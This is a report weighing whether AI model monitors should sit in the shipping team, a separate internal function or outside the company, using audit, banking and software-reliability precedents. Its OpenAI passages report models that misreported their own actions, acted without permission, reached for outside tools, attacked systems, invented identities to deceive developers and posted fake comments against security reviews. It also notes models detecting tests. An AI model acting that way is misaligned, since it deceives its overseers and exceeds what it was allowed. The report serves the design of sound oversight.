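# Should AI model monitoring report outside the team that released the model?

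## What monitoring after release involves, and what a reporting line changes

Post-deployment monitoring means watching an AI model once people are using it and acting on what turns up. It covers how the model behaves, how people use it and how it affects them. Developers usually test a model before release as well, but in controlled settings. After release, the model receives requests that nobody planned for and can give different answers to the same question. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests. Some problems therefore appear only after release, and someone has to notice them and tell a person who can act on them.

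A monitor's reporting line is the chain of managers who decide that person's tasks, pay and promotion and receive the findings. It can run to the leader of the team that built or released the model (the shipping team), to managers elsewhere in the company, or to an outside employer. The choice affects who hears first that a product has a problem, and whether that person stands to lose if the problem is real.

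Official guidance is firmer on the need for monitoring than on who should do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that NIST, the US standards agency, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for monitoring after release. But the question "Who should do monitoring?" kept coming up at three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held on the subject in 2025, with more than 250 participants.

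### What there is to watch, and who can see it

The workshops fed into a NIST publication numbered AI 800-4. Its authors, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also reviewed 87 papers, and they sorted the field into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended, or its performance has drifted.
- Operations: whether the servers and other infrastructure give consistent service.
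- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including output quality and habits such as flattering the user.
- Security: attacks, misuse, and signs that a model behaves differently when someone is watching.
- Compliance: whether the system keeps to laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts: effects that reach far beyond a single conversation.

Rao and colleagues do not give incidents their own category because they treat incident monitoring as a method that serves all six. The list reflects what practitioners and researchers discuss and does not measure how often each kind of problem occurs.

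Reporting lines matter much more for some of these categories than for others. The team that released a model wants a slow server fixed as much as anyone does. It has less incentive to act on evidence that users like the model because it flatters them, since fixing that could make the model less popular.

Different parties hold different parts of the data. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of information: which products contain a model, how people use those products, and what harm or other effects follow. Cloud hosts and model developers know most about the first, and companies that build applications on a model know how their own customers use it. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool may hold the only evidence that something went wrong, and may not know that AI was involved.

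A developer that runs its own chatbot has by far the richest record of how people use it, because staff can look at the traffic itself, while outsiders mostly see the cases that somebody reported. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of automated detection. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers live, slower and more expensive ones re-examine anything suspicious, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for failures that the live screening missed. Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which sorts a batch of chat transcripts into clusters and then has the company's model Claude label them, so that staff can discover uses they had not thought to look for. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) contrasts Clio with public incident databases, which collect single events from news coverage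 or from people who send them in.

Monitoring leaves gaps even when the developer has a good view of the traffic. Yan and colleagues found in 2025 that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in the generative AI cloud services they examined. Sidhu and colleagues take this as a sign of systematic gaps in automated coverage. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and even the developer can no longer see much of how the model is used.

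### One warning, four steps

Suppose a company updates a chat model, and over the following week the model begins to agree with users who say they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Four things have to happen, in order, before anything changes.

A classifier might flag some of the conversations, a reviewer might come across them in a sample, or a worried relative might write in. Any of these would create a warning, which is a signal that a person or tool has marked as possible evidence of harm or danger.

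Someone then has to work out whether these are a few odd conversations or a new pattern in the model's behaviour, how serious the matter is, and whether the update caused it. This takes context, which Sidhu and colleagues say includes logs of what users did and how the system responded, as well as organisational records such as design changes since release, the risks that staff had assumed, and who approved what. The team that released the model already has most of this. Rao and colleagues show how much access matters by citing an exercise in which several teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed.

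The next step is escalation, which means passing the warning to someone with more authority to act on it. In the medicine case, a reviewer tells a manager, who decides whether the warning goes further. A manager who has promised the update to customers has a reason to wait for more data, and may do so in good faith. For such cases, a company can set up a bypass channel, a protected route for staff to take a warning past their own managers.

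The law seldom requires companies to report warning signs before anyone is harmed. Under the EU's AI Act, providers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but the Act's definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and excludes near misses. California's SB 53 goes somewhat further. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if that materially raises catastrophic risk, even when nobody has been hurt. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. A chatbot that agrees with people who stop taking their medicine, before anyone falls ill, would seem to fit none of these laws, so the company's own reporting line determines who receives the warning.

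Finally, a decision-maker has to act by reversing the update, adding a restriction, or investigating and concluding that the model can stay as it is. The strongest form of this power is stop authority, the power to pause, restrict or withdraw a model without the shipping team's consent. One workshop participant asked NIST, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar chain of abilities that institutions need, from observing systems and detecting harm to notifying those affected and altering or withdrawing the system. The early warnings at OpenAI in 2026, before the intrusion at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, can also be traced through the same four steps.

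### Three places to put the monitors

In embedded monitoring, the monitors report to the leader of the team that releases the model. They work near the people who changed the model and hear about the change before release, which should help them notice and understand problems. If they convince their leader, a fix can start at once. Escalation is the weak point, because they would have to go through or around the person whose launch is in question.

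Independent internal monitoring is done by employees whose managers are not responsible for the model's release or commercial success. These employees should report bad news to senior management more readily, though not without some reluctance, since everyone in a company has some stake in its sales. But because they work outside the release team, they may learn of an update late, have to ask for logs, and spend days working out something an engineer on that team could have told them in a minute.

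External monitoring is monitoring or review by people employed outside the company, such as evaluators, auditors or regulators. No manager inside the company controls their careers, and they can hear from affected people whom the company never reaches. But they usually see the least data, a contract may limit what they can publish, and unless they are regulators with legal powers, they can only urge the company to act. Some evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of staff. Companies sometimes call them "embedded", but "resident outside evaluators" is clearer because they remain external monitors.

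Software engineers know this trade-off from independent verification and validation, in which people other than the developers check that a program matches its specification and does its job. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a committee report for the National Academies, examined the practice at NASA and describes what the US Air Force told the committee about its own experience. The Air Force said that such reviewers caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that findings took longer to reach the developers the further the reviewers were from the daily work. This account comes from a presentation, and the report gives no figures for the delay. It is plausible, though, and delay probably does more harm with a model already in use than with software still in development.

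### What a reporting line does not change

The 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, the engineering association IEEE's verification standard (IEEE, 2005), separates three kinds of independence, and a monitoring team can have one without the others.

Technical independence means that people who did not develop the software form their own understanding of it, using their own tools or shared tools that they have checked for errors. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the review and chooses what to examine, how and when. It reports its findings to the developers and their managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the budget, so nobody can weaken the review by diverting its money. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition, and NASA's *IV&V Overview* credits IEEE with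 the same three-part definition.

The 2004 edition rates five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation reviews | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified: a separate reviewer reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated: a separately run and funded reviewer works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
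| Internal: the developer's own company reviews, preferably with other staff | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded: reviewers work within the development organisation | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

The table's categories fit AI monitoring only loosely, but embedded monitoring clearly belongs in the bottom row and independent internal monitoring in the row above it. The integrated form is the interesting one for an AI company. Its reviewers attend the developers' inspections and comment on unfinished work, so they give feedback quickly, but another organisation manages and pays them. They lose some of their fresh viewpoint by working so closely with the developers.

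A monitoring group can have one of the three kinds of independence without having all three. At the time of the Shuttle study, the safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, not to the Shuttle programme, so the National Academies committee counted it as managerially independent. But part of its money for this work came from the Shuttle programme, so it was not financially independent. Moving an AI company's monitors under a different vice-president likewise changes only who manages them. They may still depend on the product's budget and rely on the shipping team's classifiers, with any blind spots those have.

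Large companies generally describe such divisions of work with the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). In this model, the first line runs an activity and manages its risks, the second provides specialist support and challenge, and the third, internal audit, checks both. Embedded monitoring is first-line work and independent internal monitoring is mostly second-line, while proposals for internal audit at AI companies would add a third line. In its 2024 text, the IIA states that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Internal audit protects its independence by splitting its reporting line. It reports to the board on its mandate, its findings and the chief auditor's appointment and dismissal (functional reporting), but can report to a senior executive on day-to-day management (administrative reporting). The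 IIA replaced the 2024 text on July 8, 2026, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds the core structure unchanged. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk specialist Norman Marks objects that the new wording for the second line is so broad that it is hard to tell who falls outside it. AI companies will also have trouble separating the lines, since a safety team that both operates a model's filters and reviews how well they work is in two lines at once.

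### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented figures helps show where warnings get lost. It starts with 100 real problems with a released model, all serious enough to deserve action, and gives each step a chance of success, given that the previous step succeeded.

Suppose embedded monitors notice 90% of problems because they are close to the model, understand 90% of those, and escalate 40% of what they understand. If decision-makers act on half of what is escalated, they act on 16% of all problems (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5). Suppose a separate internal team notices 60% of problems and understands 60% of those, but escalates 90% of what it understands, and decision-makers act on 70% of that. They then act on 23% of all problems (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7). If embedded staff detect the problems and a separate team escalates them, the share rises to 51% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7),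 or 36% if 30% of the warnings are lost in the handover.

| Problems left, out of 100 | Noticed | Understood | Escalated | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded | 90 | 81 | 32 | 16 |
| Separate | 60 | 36 | 32 | 23 |
| Embedded detection, separate escalation | 90 | 81 | 73 | 51 |
| The same, with 30% lost at handover | 90 | 81, then 57 | 51 | 36 |

The embedded and separate teams each bring 32 out of 100 problems to a decision-maker. They lose the rest at different points, so extra classifiers would do little for the embedded team, and a braver manager would do little for the separate one. On these numbers, the separate team is ahead only because decision-makers act on more of what it brings them. That lead is fragile, since the two designs would tie if embedded monitors escalated 56% of what they understood instead of 40%.

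The combined design is bound to do best, since it takes the better figure at every step. It would do worse than the separate team alone only if the handover lost more than half of all warnings.

The figures within one design can safely be multiplied, because each is conditional on the step before, but moving a figure to another design assumes that it would stay the same. The separate team's 90% escalation rate applies to the problems that this team managed to notice and understand, which may be the most obvious ones. Embedded staff would also report subtler problems, which are easier to doubt and put off, so the rate might be lower for them. The 90% for noticing would fall too if the leader of a shipping team spoke less freely around monitors whose findings bypass the leader, as might happen. That figure may already be too high, since IEEE values technical independence because people close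 to a design overlook subtle errors in it.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A team that escalated everything would score 100% on escalation, but its decision-makers would soon stop reading its reports. Sidhu and colleagues count the human work of sorting through alerts as a significant burden. The example also treats all problems as equally serious and ignores time, although a fix on the first day may be worth several in the third month. Outside monitors would need their own row, and its first two figures would depend largely on how much data the company let them see.

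## The case for keeping monitoring inside the team that built the model

Supporters of embedded monitoring think that the hardest part is telling a real problem from a harmless oddity, and that the people who built a model do this best. A chat model's traffic changes constantly for harmless reasons, such as a school term starting, a large customer adopting the model, or an update making its answers longer. An engineer who worked on the update expects some of these changes and can tell when something else has changed. If the model starts agreeing with people who stop taking their medicine, that engineer may remember that the latest training rewarded it for sounding supportive, and quickly identify a likely cause.

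Builders can also test the guess by sending the same messages to the new version and the previous one, which they still have, and comparing the answers. If only the new version agrees with the patients, the update is probably the cause, and the same people can reverse it, change the model's standing instructions, or retrain the model.

Supporters also argue that having to deal with complaints about a model gives a team a reason to build it properly. If others monitor the model, the team can forget about it. Supporters therefore expect monitoring by the team itself to prevent some faults as well as find them.

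### Why most alarms are false

Context is valuable to reviewers because even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations a day, and 10 of them are serious enough that someone should act. An automated monitor catches 99% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day it flags 9.9 serious conversations (0.99 × 10) and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.001 × 999,990). Reviewers therefore receive roughly 1,010 alerts, of which about 1% (9.9 ÷ 1,010) are real.

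There are 99,999 harmless conversations for every serious one, so even a very accurate monitor, with a tiny error rate on harmless conversations, produces far more false alerts than true ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. The table shows what would and would not help.

| Change to the example | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
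| The monitor catches every serious conversation | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The monitor wrongly flags 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Serious conversations are ten times as common | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| A well-informed person sorts the alerts first | 8.9 | 100 | 8% |

In the last row, a reviewer who knows the product correctly dismisses 90% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, leaving about 109 alerts a day to investigate further. Adding this reviewer helps nearly as much as a tenfold improvement in the monitor, but misses about one serious case a day.

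Sorting alerts also has to be quick. At three minutes each, 1,010 alerts take about 50 hours, which is a day's work for six or seven people. If reviewers had to request logs and question an engineer, and each alert took half an hour, the company would need more than sixty people. These times are invented, but the ratio is believable. False alarms also tend to come in batches. If an update makes the model recite warnings from medicine leaflets, several hundred alerts may have the same innocent cause, and someone who knows about the change can dismiss them together.

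All this is a good argument for giving reviewers context, but a weaker one for having the model's team manage them, since a reviewer who reports to another department could sit beside the builders and read the same record of changes. Supporters of embedding can answer that much of the useful context is never written down. Engineers mention over lunch that a training run looked strange, but they may not do so in front of someone whose job is to report it to senior management.

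### Who carries the pager

Software companies faced a version of this question long before chatbots, and two of the largest gave different answers.

Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summarized the case for keeping monitoring with the builders in a 2006 interview with *ACM Queue*: "You build it, you run it." Under the older practice, developers handed finished programs to a separate operations department to run, but Amazon's developers ran their own services. Vogels said that this had greatly improved quality, because it brought developers into daily contact with the running software and its customers. It also made developers bear the consequences of their own bad work, since the alarm for a service that fails at night wakes one of the people who wrote it.

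Google began organising its site reliability engineers as a team in 2003. They are software engineers who keep services running, and they report through their own managers instead of the product's. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) explains how they avoid constant quarrels with developers, who want to release new features while the reliability engineers want nothing to break. Both sides first agree on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which allows 1,000 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Developers can release what they like while some of the budget remains. Once they have used it up, they can release only urgent fixes until the service is back within its target.

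Google aims to keep routine operational work below half of its reliability engineers' time. If a service needs too much attention, the engineers can also return it to its developers, who must then answer the alarms themselves. Developers make their software reliable enough to avoid this, so Google's separate team relies in part on Amazon's principle.

The Google example suggests that monitors can be separate from the development team and still know the product well. Reliability engineers have a different manager from the developers, but they read and change the code and often work with the same service for a long time.

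Neither tradition applies neatly to the AI harms that matter most. "You build it, you run it" works because a system's failures affect the people who built it. A server crash wakes the developer responsible, but a model can flatter its users without setting off any alert, and its usage may even rise. The problem affects the builders only if someone else finds it and brings it to them.

Error budgets can miss rare but serious harm. The 10 serious conversations in the earlier example are 0.001% of the traffic, so a budget of 0.1% would allow a hundred times as many. A company could set a second, much smaller budget for serious harm, but reasonable reviewers disagree about which cases count, so the total would depend on who did the reviewing. Counting failed requests doesn't require that kind of judgment. Handing a dangerous service back to its builders wouldn't solve the problem either, because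 they would then be the only people watching it.

### OpenAI puts its safety teams under research

OpenAI moved towards the embedded arrangement in July 2026. Chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which draws on reporting by Wired. Glaese, who had been head of alignment (the work of making models do what people intend), became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese.

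Chen gave the reasons in the memo and in a statement to Wired. OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before." Chen wanted safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development" so that it would shape decisions about models, products and launches earlier and more directly.

The case for keeping monitoring inside the team rests mostly on timing. A safety team involved from the start can change how the company trains a model, while one that first sees the model shortly before launch can do little except approve or delay it. Timing also matters after release, because monitors' findings about a live model have to reach the people training the next one while they can still use them, and shorter release cycles leave less time for that.

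The new structure is similar to embedded monitoring but not identical. One executive now answers for both research and safety, and so must weigh a model's progress against warnings about it. But researchers build models and other staff sell them, so safety teams inside a research organisation may be closer to the model than to sales targets. Chen's change also covered safety work in general, most of which takes place before release, not just the monitoring of live models.

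According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, OpenAI placed its safety organisation under a research lead for the second time in less than two years. The repetition may reflect a settled preference, or it may be a sign that the earlier arrangement did not last.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Heidecke's work had included evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI calls preparedness. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* mentions that when Heidecke left, the company still had a separate head of preparedness, hired earlier in 2026 to deal with severe risks. A month later, that part of the organisation was in dispute.

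The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's own models had attacked Hugging Face. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the newspaper's account, as summarized by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. The company called this streamlining before its planned stock market listing. Nobody seemed to have lost a job, but Constantin worried that no single team now had the whole picture.

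An OpenAI spokesperson denied the story, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" and that the team had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) at first repeated the newspaper's claim but now includes the denial and an apology for inaccurate information. Engadget's editors understood that the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report as of August 18.

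The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Constantin notes in an update that nobody disputes that senior staff divide the work by subject. The disagreement is over whether people organised this way still form a team, and part of it may be about what "team" means. Whether they do could matter in practice when a warning spans several subjects, for instance if a model that has become better at hacking is also becoming better at improving AI systems. A head of preparedness was responsible for combining such evidence. By OpenAI's description, the three leaders' first common manager is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

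### A release that safety staff helped to stop

OpenAI's safety staff still had some power after the reorganisation. On August 18, the day of that dispute, the company also announced that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company had found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in Astra, a model then in development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* quotes Glaese telling reporters that OpenAI had set requirements for safe development which "vary with the level of risk that we see." Such requirements partly serve the purpose of an error budget, because staff settle some of the argument before any particular model is at stake.

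A clearer test came in September, when OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers had raised concerns about the model during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report, says they found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had or had not done, went on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

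Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28, and that Jain publicly explained that the company wanted development to be safe whether a model was still in-house or already with users.

OpenAI gave up a commercially valuable launch that was weeks away when it scrapped Astra 6.1. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users were promising to switch to models from Anthropic, a rival. The loss was smaller than the word "scrapping" suggests, because OpenAI said it would build later versions on the same base model.

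This is good evidence against the strong claim that safety staff inside a research organisation cannot stop a product. It does not show that Jain had the authority to halt the launch against the wishes of senior executives, because they may have agreed readily. OpenAI was under close scrutiny after the Hugging Face intrusion, and another incident would have been embarrassing just before a stock market listing. Executives might have resisted more in a quieter year.

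One shelved model also doesn't show how many other warnings led to no action. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published findings about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's own checks had not kept off the market. Jackson recounts that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

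The GPT-6.1 decision was also a check before release, which probably made it easier than acting on monitoring after release. Somebody has to approve or reject a model by its launch date. After release, the model stays in use unless somebody raises the question of withdrawing it, and staff can always wait another week for more data. By then customers have built products on the model, so withdrawing it breaks those products and amounts to admitting that the launch was a mistake. Safety staff who can hold back an unreleased model may find it much harder to recall one with millions of users.

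### When the judge of a warning also pays for acting on it

The main objection to embedded monitoring is that the people who judge a warning also stand to lose from acting on it. Jackson applies this argument to whole companies, crediting OpenAI for its decision but arguing that a business with strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market should not decide whether that model is safe enough, and that its competitors may behave worse. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide. The argument also applies within a company, where the leader of a release has more to lose from a recall than a colleague in another department. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats owning a risk and overseeing it as separate responsibilities.

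Monitoring can go wrong even when everyone is honest. When 99 alerts in 100 are false, a manager who says "this is probably nothing" is right almost every time. That makes it hard for anyone, including the manager, to tell good judgement from wishful thinking.

The usual practice of judging reviewers by the percentage of real cases among the alerts they pass on can favor the worse reviewer. In the earlier example, suppose the reviewer is a little too keen to clear the list and dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also half of the real alerts. About 55 alerts a day remain, of which 5, or 9%, are real. The careful reviewer's percentage was slightly lower, at 8%, but that reviewer kept nearly twice as many serious cases.

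A company can catch this by having a second person check a random sample of the alerts the first one dismissed. With 100 dismissed alerts a day, the second reader would find about 3 serious cases a month among those dismissed by the careful reviewer and about 16 among those dismissed by the hasty one. The second reader needs enough context to recognise a serious case but can take a day over it, so they do not have to be on the team that built the model. They probably should not be, because the same wish to clear the list could then affect both readings.

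Supporters of embedding reply that separating the monitors would replace one failure with another, because separate monitors learn less and learn it later. The US Air Force's independent software reviewers did report problems later, though they also found more of them. With a live model, the harm from delay can at least be estimated. In the example, every extra day means 10 more serious conversations.

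Suppose a separate team always takes five days longer than the builders to understand a fault, and the fault affects 50 serious conversations in that time. The builders usually act at once, but sometimes they talk themselves into waiting 30 days, and the fault affects 300. The two arrangements do equally badly if the builders wait in one case out of six, and embedded monitoring is better if they wait less often. If the separate team had live access to the logs and the record of changes, and this cut its delay to one day, the break-even point would fall to one case in thirty.

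## The case for a separate monitoring function inside the company

Supporters of independent internal monitoring argue that monitors in another department can report problems with a release with less risk to their own pay and promotion, because the bad news doesn't hurt the person who writes their appraisal. Since they are still employees, the company can also show them users' conversations, training records and unreleased models that it would hesitate to show an outsider.

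A hypothetical example shows how much a bonus could matter even when everyone is honest. Suppose a monitor gains 10 points of credit for escalating a problem that proves real and loses 1 point for a false alarm. Every escalation also delays the product, which reduces the monitor's bonus by 3 points. If *p* is the probability that the problem is real, the monitor gains from escalating when 10*p* − (1 − *p*) − 3 is above zero, or when *p* is above about 36%. Without the bonus, the monitor escalates whenever *p* is above about 9%. The lower threshold brings many more real problems to a decision-maker, along with more false alarms.

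Moving the monitor to another department removes only the bonus. If the new manager hates being embarrassed and the penalty for a false alarm rises from 1 point to 6, escalating is worthwhile only when *p* is above 37.5%, so the company gains nothing from the reorganisation.

### Watching the model and checking the watchers

In the three lines model, a separate function can be in the second line, where it monitors the AI model continuously, or in the third, where it periodically audits whether that monitoring works.

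In the earlier example of a chat model that agrees with people who stop taking their medicine, second-line monitors would read flagged conversations every day, ask the shipping team what had changed and press for a fix. Auditors would come later and might add known bad conversations to the logs to see whether the classifier flags them, or pick ten old warnings and trace who received each one and how long that took. They would not normally reassess the conversations themselves.

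*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) begins its argument with the board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace the company's executives. Non-executive directors, however, work part-time and depend on what those executives choose to tell them. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the people doing the work know more than the people who must answer for it. A chief risk officer can tell the board how high the risk is, and a chief auditor, who reports to the board, can tell it if the method behind that estimate is flawed.

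Schuett expects auditors to find weak practices that insiders have reasons to overlook. A company may never have tested for some dangerous ability, or its laboratory results may not carry over to real use. The people who build a model often also run the tests during training, and they may unknowingly play down worrying results. Companies have promised to pause development if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities, but a pause would cost so much that the staff involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether anyone takes the promise seriously.

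Most of these examples concern work before release, but the same pressure exists after release, when someone has to decide whether an alert justifies a recall.

Auditors could also give employees a way to raise concerns with the board without going through their managers. In Schuett's hypothetical example, an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but a research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to the auditors, who could go to the board, and sensitive details would stay inside the company. Schuett concedes that this is not a typical job for auditors.

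Schuett describes the proposal's drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods and delayed the launch by further weeks or months. Senior managers can informally influence auditors who are independent on paper. Few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett judges that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, but could not test this at an AI company because none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function at the time.

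### How an AI company could set up internal audit

Schuett left the practical design open. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses four design choices: what auditors examine, who employs them, how often they conduct audits and what they may see.

They divide the possible scope into three levels. Applied to the medicine case, the levels look like this:

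| Level | What auditors would check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether the classifier catches the dangerous conversations, even when users word them differently | Whether anyone acts on the flags |
| System | Whether logs record the conversations, alerts reach a person and staff can reverse the update | How often the model gives such answers |
| Governance | Who could order a reversal, and whether the warning reached them | Whether the classifier and the logs work |

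Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap, and their findings last because companies seldom change who has authority over which decisions. But these audits can be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had written risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to fix known weaknesses that attackers then exploited. The system level matters most for monitoring after release because it covers the path from a logged conversation to a person who can respond.

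Choosing who employs the auditors involves a trade-off between credibility and secrecy. A company's own auditors know its systems and work within its security, but outsiders may doubt that the company can judge itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows least about how the company works, and the company must share its secrets most widely. The firm may also hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief auditor on staff who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British online bank, began with fully outsourced audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

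Audits can improve daily monitoring of a chatbot, but they are too slow to replace it. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major AI model releases, so about three new models could appear between annual audits. An unscheduled rapid review still takes six to eight weeks. If a fault causes 10 serious conversations a day, as in the earlier example, it will cause between 420 and 560 before the auditors report.

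Continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks the company's controls, would shorten the wait. But the auditors would then be running something close to their own monitoring system, which someone would also have to check.

The last choice is access, and Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information:

- Structural: organisation charts, policies and board minutes.
- Procedural: written procedures and system documentation.
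- Operational: interviews, walkthroughs and incident records.
- Technical: logs, test results, code and the model's weights.

With only the first two kinds of information, auditors can confirm that a sensible procedure exists but not that anyone follows it. Operational information shows how staff adapt or bypass the rules under pressure. Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief with the weights could run the model without any safeguards. A company could still give auditors limited access, as OpenAI did when it let the evaluator Apollo Research inspect the written reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. When even that is impossible, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state plainly that they can offer only limited assurance.

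### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks have a longer record of separating the people who build models from those who question them. They use statistical models to estimate losses and decide who gets credit. A model's developer is not the best person to question it. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its main principle was "effective challenge", defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

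A monitor needs the competence to understand a problem, an incentive to escalate it, and enough influence to get someone to act. A separate reporting line mainly helps with the incentive. It may reduce competence if the monitor no longer hears what the builders know, and it adds influence only if senior managers take the new department seriously.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

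The new guidance still calls for effective challenge by people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The regulators still warn that model developers and validators may have conflicting incentives, but they now add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They say auditors should generally judge whether the validators' work is rigorous, not repeat it.

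Banking regulators have kept the aim of independent judgement, but they do not treat a separate department as evidence of it. This weakens the argument from banking that AI monitors need their own department. A company that moves its monitors into one would still have to show that they find problems and that somebody acts on them.

The new guidance also has less force. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which rescinded the 2011 guidance, supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from the new text, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The law firm Davis Polk describes this as a deliberate break, because examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it were law. The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents, calling them novel and rapidly evolving, so SR 26-2 does not cover even a bank's own customer chatbot. They planned to ask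 for information on how banks use these systems.

### Who may monitor under the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about jobs. In Commitment 8, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, signatories promise "defining clear responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at all levels of the organisation. They also promise to give the people responsible enough resources and to promote a healthy risk culture. Measure 8.1 then names four responsibilities and describes who would suitably hold each:

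| Responsibility | What it involves | Suitable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as a head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking risk management, including risk assessments | An executive such as a chief risk officer |
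| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function |

Under the code, the executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities", such as research and product development, where these may produce systemic risk. On its face, this rule bars one person from both running research and monitoring its risks, so an executive in charge of both, as OpenAI has had since July 2026, could not fill the role.

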